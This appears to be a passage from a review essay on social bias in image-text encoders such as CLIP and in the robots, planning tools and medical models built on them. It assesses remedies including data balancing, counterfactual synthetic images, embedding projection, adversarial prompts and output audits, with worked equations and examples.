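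The portraits don't show a person's job or criminal record, so every choice was unjustified. Hundt and colleagues argue that the robot should do nothing when given such commands. It left both blocks in place in only 33% of trials, and even then it might have failed at the task rather than detected that the command made no sense.

The result bears on whether bias in a frozen encoder survives inside a larger trained system. Associations between words and faces affected the robot's actions even though its developers had trained it only to move objects around a table. CLIP is the likely source, since that training was unlikely to teach the robot to link crime with race. But the experiment didn't test the same robot with a different encoder, and the associations couldn't be traced to captions because OpenAI's training data is private.

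The study also counts any statistically significant difference between groups as a "malignant stereotype". With so many trials, even a gap of 0.6 points could be significant, so the size of each difference and its link to the command are more informative than the number of significant results. The robot also handled simulated blocks with photographs on them, which is very different from interacting with people.

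### Robots that receive descriptions of people

The later study by Azeem and colleagues is about language models that choose a robot's actions from written descriptions. It uses a standard method for robot control. If $i$ is the prompt and $A$ the set of actions the robot can take, the robot chooses

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\in A}p(a\mid i)$$

which is the action whose description the language model considers the most probable continuation of the prompt. In one task, the prompt says that a manufacturing robot must decide whether its trust in a person is low, medium or high. Others ask how close to stand, whom to rescue first or which of two people should take notes in a meeting. The researchers changed only the description of the person, using terms for gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. When a task involved two people, they averaged the results over both orders of mention,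 because a model might favour whoever comes first.

The models labelled people as untrustworthy if they were described as "gypsy" or "mute", but not if they were described as "European" or "able-bodied". In an article for Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute about the published study, Lindahl (2025) reports that every model tested was prone to discrimination and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

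These tests for discrimination used only text, not images or a moving robot. The researchers assume that a robot might learn someone's characteristics from conversation or its cameras and then include them in the prompt. A robot that never mentions these characteristics in its prompts would avoid this problem, though it could still respond to a person's appearance through an image encoder. The study is good evidence of bias in language models used for robot decisions, but it doesn't show that the bias comes from image captions.

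*Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) studies a robot that navigates using images. A model receives a map with several routes, each leading to a different member of a human resources department, and decides which route the robot should take. Over 100 runs with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1, the models consistently sent the robot to the same person, Mary. The paper suggests that Mary's age, gender and cultural background made her seem more experienced with sensitive requests. The result shows an unequal workload, and the explanation is plausible, but a fair test of it would swap these details between the staff members and check whether the robot's choice followed them.

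### Newer models that output actions directly

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually build them by fine-tuning an image-text model on recordings of robot actions. *A Survey on Vision Language Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, 2025) describes the same approach for cars.

This fine-tuning can weaken some of what the original model learned. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) tests such models by asking a question and having the robot place an object on the picture that answers it. The models did well on simple visual categories such as colour and shape, but much worse on questions that required broader knowledge. Stereotypes might fade along with that knowledge, since linking a face with a job also takes more than recognising colour and shape. Or they might persist while useful knowledge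 is lost. The test doesn't cover social groups, so it can't show which happens.

Safety tests published in 2026 mostly examine risks other than bias. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026), which tests how models respond when an instruction conflicts with the scene, cites work on dangerous situations, impossible commands and knowing when not to act. *Libra-VLA* (2026) gives a general warning, without measurements, that its model may inherit biases from the data used to train its underlying image-text model. No published study appears to have repeated the 2022 experiment with a current vision-language-action model, although this would be straightforward because the portraits and commands already exist.

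### Satellite images and city planning

Image-text embeddings can also help estimate a district's characteristics from satellite images. In *UrbanCLIP* (2023), Yan, Wen and colleagues used an open image-to-text model to describe satellite images of Chinese cities, then trained an encoder on the images and descriptions with a contrastive loss and a text-prediction loss. They used the resulting vectors to predict population, economic output and carbon emissions in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Their method improved $R^2$ by an average of 6.1% over the best earlier methods.

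The concern about bias comes from separate work on language models. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate places around the world. On factual topics, the ratings could be fairly accurate, with rank correlations of up to 0.89 with real data. But the models also rated places with poorer living conditions, including most of Africa, lower on qualities such as attractiveness, morality and intelligence. The rank correlation between these ratings and living conditions reached 0.70.

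The link from geographic bias to planning is inferred from two studies that used different models and asked different questions. The concern is that a model could describe poorer districts unfavourably, an encoder could learn from the descriptions, and a planning department could rely on the resulting estimates. But a model that rates the morality of a region's residents unfairly might still describe its roofs and roads accurately. *UrbanCLIP* measured the accuracy of its estimates and did not test whether biased descriptions distorted them or changed a planning decision.

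The last stage of training may also correct some of the bias, because *UrbanCLIP* fits its final predictions to real statistics. If the descriptions always made poor districts sound emptier than they are, the predictor could learn to associate the resulting vectors with larger populations than the descriptions suggest, and its estimates would still be accurate. The risk is greater when a city uses the predictor in places without reliable statistics, because the relationship it learned elsewhere may not hold there. Those places could also benefit most from satellite estimates, but the method was tested on four large cities, so we can't tell from the results how well it would work in them.

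Planning software can treat neighbourhoods unequally even if it uses no biased text. Azeem and colleagues cite research in which algorithms for disaster response and delivery robots reproduced patterns of segregation by age and race in the cities they served. For example, if a delivery robot takes the shortest routes from a depot in a wealthy district, people in poorer districts farther away may get slower service, and correcting the captions would not change those routes.

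## Which remedies work, and at what stage?

A developer can try to remove bias by changing the training data, changing the loss used in training, correcting the finished embedding, or testing and adjusting the final system's output. Balancing the data of a web-scale encoder requires retraining the encoder, while some corrections to an embedding need only a few prompts. Several of these remedies lower bias scores, but there is much less evidence that any of them makes decisions about people fairer.

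### Balancing the image-text pairs

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models, most of them on a billion image-text pairs each, to test what data balancing can do. They distinguished association bias, in this case between gender and occupations, from representation bias, a general preference for one group. A model has representation bias if it gives "man" a higher probability than "woman" for pictures that show no evidence of either.

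Their algorithm gives each pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of keeping it. Let $s$ be 1 if the pair concerns a woman and 0 if it doesn't, let $y$ be 1 if it concerns a particular occupation, and let $\pi$ be the desired share of women. The weights must approximately satisfy

$$E[q(s-\pi)]=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad E[q(s-\pi)y]=0$$

The left-hand condition sets women's share of all retained pairs to $\pi$, and the right-hand condition does the same within the occupation. For example, if 800 "nurse" pairs show women and 200 show men, keeping all the men's pairs and a quarter of the women's gives 200 of each. Over the whole dataset, the method discarded only about 10% of the pairs.

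Representation bias depended mostly on the data a model was trained on last. Using balanced data for only the final 10% of training strongly reduced it. Association bias fell more gradually as the total time spent on balanced data increased, whether that data came first or last. A short round of fine-tuning on balanced data could therefore correct a model's general preference for "man" but leave most of its occupational stereotypes in place.

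Indirect links may be one reason. A model might still associate "pilot" with men because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. Balancing gender against such related concepts too, including "computer" and "briefcase", further reduced representation bias but made the correction of association bias less effective, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

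In a larger test, the researchers showed SigLIP one man and one woman and had it choose which one had a given occupation. For the most skewed occupation, balancing the data reduced the gap between how often the model chose the man and the woman from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on FairFace. On two other sets of photographs, the gap fell from 38.2 to 33.7 and from 28.4 to 20.5. Because the researchers changed the data themselves, this is better evidence of cause than the correlations in LAION-400M. But most of the bias remained. Balancing also changes both who appears in the pictures and what the captions mention, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

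Balancing also removed a disproportionate number of pairs that included people. In the CLIP models, this improved object classification but hurt retrieval, where many of the test images show people. With SigLIP and better-filtered data, both tasks improved slightly. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues still conclude that balancing is not enough to make finished systems behave fairly.

Balancing is easier when a developer is adapting a model to one task and has group labels. The clearest success of this kind is GroupCoOp's balanced training in the hair-colour task described earlier.

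### Different people in the same role

If a dataset has too few male nurses, a developer can generate some. Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *They're All Doctors*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model writes captions for about 270 professions without mentioning gender or race, such as "A nurse preparing medication in a hospital's patient room."
2. An image generator makes several pictures for each caption.
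3. Another model marks the person's hair, face, arms and legs.
4. A second generator repaints those areas to show different people, leaving the clothes, tools and room as they were.

The result is about 100,000 images of people at work. Training pulls all the versions of a scene towards the same caption and towards one another. The clothes and tools then predict the word "nurse", and gender adds nothing to the prediction. Finally, the researchers average the weights of the new model with those of the original CLIP, which limits how much of CLIP's original ability is lost.

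They measured bias by searching for professions among face photographs. If $r_a$ is group $a$'s share of the top 1,000 results and $e_a$ its expected share, the skew is

$$\max_a\ln\frac{r_a}{e_a}$$

With equal weight on the two models, gender skew on FairFace fell from 0.26 to 0.13 and racial skew from 0.41 to 0.25. On another set of photographs, the average difference in similarity between women and men for 20 strongly biased professions fell from 0.0145 to 0.00645. At a temperature of 0.01, the original gap would multiply the odds of a label by 4.3, and the smaller gap by 1.9.

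The method lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68% to 61%. Giving the new model a weight of up to 0.2 avoided this loss, but fairness improved less. For a smaller version of CLIP, gender skew on the second set of photographs stayed at 0.19. The method also depends on image generators, which produce stereotyped images themselves and sometimes don't follow instructions.

### Should captions mention gender and race?

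A developer who rewrites captions could leave gender and race out, replace gendered words with neutral ones, or state both accurately.

The best argument for leaving categories such as race out of captions is that the caption writer often doesn't know which ones apply. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that people have to place themselves in these categories, so a caption based on appearance is a guess. Leaving race out would also end the habit of mentioning it for Black and Asian babies but hardly ever for white ones.

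Neutral wording matches how people search, since they usually type "pilot" and not "Asian male pilot", as Abdel Magid and colleagues point out. In the Stable Diffusion study discussed earlier, women were 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those whose captions had no gender word. Replacing every gender word with a neutral one would raise the second figure to 25% without adding any pictures, but men would still be 75% of the engineers. Captions that just say "nurse" are already neutral, yet a model trained on them still learns to associate nurses with women if most of the pictures show women. This may be why gender-neutral pretraining narrowed some performance gaps but had no consistent effect on bias amplification.

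Some uses of a model may require it to describe gender or race accurately. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues object that a model blind to gender might not distinguish "father" from "mother". Their balanced models showed no significant loss in telling men from women, so weakening a stereotype doesn't require removing gendered words. Some associations are also historically correct. Berg and colleagues note that one would expect nineteenth-century dockworkers to be mostly men. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) lists captioning for blind people among the uses that could harm individuals directly. Some blind people want to know a person's race in some contexts.

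These arguments are mostly about different captions, so a single policy makes little sense. When the person's own description is available and relevant, stating it seems right, as long as writers do so equally often for every group. When the writer would have to guess, a neutral word is better. None of these studies compared the three policies in the same encoder. The closest test is the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, in which neither deleting demographic words from the reports nor adding them significantly changed the racial gap in false alarms.

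### Removing a direction from the embedding

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, correct a finished model without any images, labels or training. They write prompts that name the unwanted attribute, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and use the prompts' vectors as the columns of a matrix $A$. The projection matrix is

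$$P_0=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying a text vector by $P_0$ removes everything in it that a combination of the columns of $A$ could produce.

Consider an invented embedding with two dimensions. The first number is how strongly a text concerns doctors, and the second is positive for men and negative for women. Let "doctor" be $(0.96,\,0.28)$, "male doctor" $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and "female doctor" $(0.8,\,-0.6)$. The cosine similarity of "doctor" is 0.94 with "male doctor" and 0.60 with "female doctor". Now let $A$ contain only the difference between the two gendered prompts, $(0,\,1.2)$. Then

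$$P_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad P_0\begin{pmatrix}0.96\\0.28\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.96\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

Scaled back to length one, "doctor" becomes $(1,\,0)$, and its similarity to both gendered prompts is 0.8.

The choice of $A$ matters a great deal. If its columns are the two gendered prompts themselves, they span the whole plane, so $P_0$ is zero and "doctor" is removed along with gender. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to plain projection in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, since a prompt about a female doctor contains "doctor" as well as "female". A real embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so the loss would be partial. Using the difference between the prompts avoids this loss, but "male doctor" and "female doctor" also both become $(1,\,0)$, so someone who searches for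 female doctors gets the same results as someone who searches for male ones.

Lian and colleagues therefore keep part of the gender component. They also prove that correcting the text alone can change its similarity to an image by at most $\sqrt{2\ell}$, where $\ell$ is one minus the cosine similarity between the text's old and new vectors. This limit can be too loose to rule out a changed label. Full removal in the example gives $\ell=0.04$ and a limit of 0.28, but a gap of 0.016 was enough to change a label in the earlier nurse example. Ruling out a change that large would require $\ell$ to be below about 0.00013.

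Chuang and colleagues found plain projection unreliable and added a calibration step. This step takes pairs of prompts that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", and moves their embeddings closer together. The table gives CLIP's worst-group accuracy at classifying hair colour in CelebA.

| Text vectors | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
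| Original | 75.9% | 72.8% |
| Plain projection | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| Projection with calibration | 82.2% | 76.1% |

Plain projection harmed the group that most needed help, and calibration more than reversed this. (The 61.4% may be a copying error, since the same score, average and gap also appear for ViT-L/14 on the bird images.)

The calibrated method did less well when another team tested it. Both teams used the same size of CLIP model and the same face dataset. Chuang and colleagues reported that age skew fell from 0.797 to 0.641, but *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* reports that it rose from 0.617 to 0.701. Both found that gender skew fell. The starting scores differ, so the teams probably used different prompts or settings. Since such choices can turn a reduction in skew into an increase, the method needs testing wherever someone uses it.

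### Learning the correction

Berg and colleagues train a correction instead of calculating it. They put two learned vectors in front of each text query and leave both encoders frozen. A small classifier, the adversary, predicts the gender of the person in a photograph from the photograph's similarity scores with phrases such as "a photo of a smart person". Training adjusts the two vectors to make the adversary's predictions less accurate. If the adversary can't predict gender from the scores, they carry little information about gender.

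The adversary could also fail because the embedding had become useless. When the researchers trained only against the adversary, skew fell by 69%, but image retrieval became 25% worse. Adding the ordinary contrastive loss prevented this, and skew still fell by 52%, from 0.233 to 0.113, with almost no loss of ImageNet accuracy. Training took about three hours on one graphics processor and required face photographs labelled by gender.

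The correction transferred only partly to new photographs. Vectors that reduced skew by 69% on FairFace reduced it by 37% on a second face dataset, UTKFace, where another measure of bias rose by 17%. Vectors trained on UTKFace reduced skew on FairFace by 8%. Berg and colleagues tested rankings of faces and did not test decisions about people.

Neither of these methods changes the image vectors, which can be biased in a different way from the text. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a man's portrait is at $(0.60,\,0.80)$ and a woman's at $(0.50,\,-0.87)$. The corrected "doctor" vector, $(1,\,0)$, still scores the man 0.60 and the woman 0.50. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* found this kind of mismatch between the encoders. Besides the difference in gender-science bias described earlier, the image encoder had a significant bias linking men with careers, while the text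 encoder had a significant racial bias.

The paper's remedy adds a small trained network after both frozen encoders, which estimates the biased part of each vector and subtracts it. Training aligns the biased parts of images and texts, and makes phrases such as "male dancer" and "female dancer" interchangeable after the subtraction. Training also preserves the original similarities between images and texts.

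For one CLIP model, the correction reduced gender skew on FairFace from 0.218 to 0.080 and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points. Age skew fell less, from 0.657 to 0.608. On FACET, which has photographs of whole people, gender skew fell only from 0.478 to 0.446. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) reports that FACET is about 76% men. If the measure expects an even split, picking photographs at random would already give a skew of about 0.42, and the correction removed roughly half of the skew above that level.

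### A fairness penalty that did not replicate

FairCLIP, which Luo and colleagues published in 2024, changes the training objective. It fine-tunes CLIP with the loss

$$L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\sum_a d(D,D_a)$$

where $D$ is the distribution of similarity scores between the images in a batch and their own texts, and $D_a$ is the same distribution for group $a$. The Sinkhorn distance $d$ is roughly the cost of reshaping one distribution into the other. Luo and colleagues used eye scans paired with clinical notes, and claimed that the penalty made CLIP both fairer and more accurate at detecting glaucoma.

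Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, could not confirm either improvement. They found that the published code calculated similarity scores differently from the original paper and rescaled each group's scores before comparing them. Luo and colleagues had also chosen their best models on the test set, which tends to inflate results. Bakker and colleagues reran the code with a separate validation set and wrote a second version that followed the original paper's description.

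The penalty did reduce the distances it was meant to reduce. For Black patients, the distance averaged about 12,200 after ordinary fine-tuning and 31 with the penalty for race. But the AUROC fell from 70.1% to 66.3%, and the equalized odds difference between racial groups rose from 12.1 to 14.9. The results varied so much over three runs that the rise in unfairness may be chance. Fairness scores for ethnicity and language improved, also within wide margins, while accuracy fell. The second version roughly matched ordinary fine-tuning for gender and did worse for race. (FairCLIP's better results on chest X-rays, mentioned earlier, come from other researchers and other data.)

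The penalty probably fails because it acts on the wrong similarities. It equalises how well scans match their own clinical notes, but the diagnosis depends on whether a scan is closer to "A photo of glaucoma" or "A photo of non-glaucoma". No term in the loss equalises errors in that comparison.

### What holds up under equal tuning

New methods often look better than the baseline because their developers tuned them more carefully. Tan and colleagues used more than 10,000 GPU hours to search for the best settings for each of about a dozen remedies on seven image datasets. They tuned ordinary training, which has no fairness step, just as carefully, and most remedies did not reliably beat it. In ordinary training, the choice of optimiser, learning rate and pretrained weights affected fairness more than the network's depth or the batch size did.

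The exception was RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and was not designed for fairness. On average, it improved results for the worst-off group on six datasets and left them unchanged on the seventh. But it often helped the better-off group more, so the gap between groups grew slightly on five of the seven datasets. These results come from Tan and colleagues' own figures, although they describe consistent gains in parity.

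SFID, a remedy designed for CLIP, narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women in a CelebA task from 16.0 to 13.7 points, but it did so by lowering accuracy for both groups, from 83.4% to 80.1% for one and from 67.4% to 66.4% for the other. Tan and colleagues propose a "no-harm" test that rejects such a result because it requires every group's error to be no higher than under well-tuned ordinary training. They did not test FairCLIP, calibrated projection or adversarial prompts, so it is unknown how those would compare.

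Several remedies improved both accuracy and fairness on the Waterbirds images but not on photographs of people. Success with birds on unusual backgrounds, which Chuang and colleagues also report, is therefore weak evidence that a remedy reduces social bias.

### Testing the finished system

Adjusting the output can take less work than any other remedy. In the COCO experiment described earlier, moving the cut-off for labelling someone a man removed nearly all the measured amplification. Checking the output is also the only way to tell whether an earlier remedy helped anyone, because decisions can remain unfair even when the embedding score improves.

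The invented employer from earlier scores photographs by their similarity to "a photo of a reliable worker". Suppose a correction raises group B's average from 0.240 to 0.245, which halves the association score $d$ from 0.5 to 0.25. The table gives group B's selection rate divided by group A's.

| Threshold | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.230 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 0.250 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
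| 0.270 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 0.290 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

With an association score of 0.25, which counts as small, an employer who selects only the top few per cent would choose people from group B at about half the rate of group A, well below the regulators' 80% rule of thumb.

The test should therefore run the finished system, at its real threshold, on people similar to those it will be used on. It should report errors for each group separately, because a gap can shrink only because errors rose in the group that had fewer. It should also cover combinations of groups, such as race and sex together. Suppose a model detects an illness in 80% of white men and Black women who have it, but in 60% of white women and Black men. If the four groups are the same size, detection is 70% for each race and for each sex, so an audit that checked race and sex separately would miss the gap.

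Such tests need a lot of data. Estimating a detection rate of about 70% to within 5 percentage points takes around 320 ill patients, so four groups need nearly 1,300. Splitting each group into three age bands raises that to almost 3,900.
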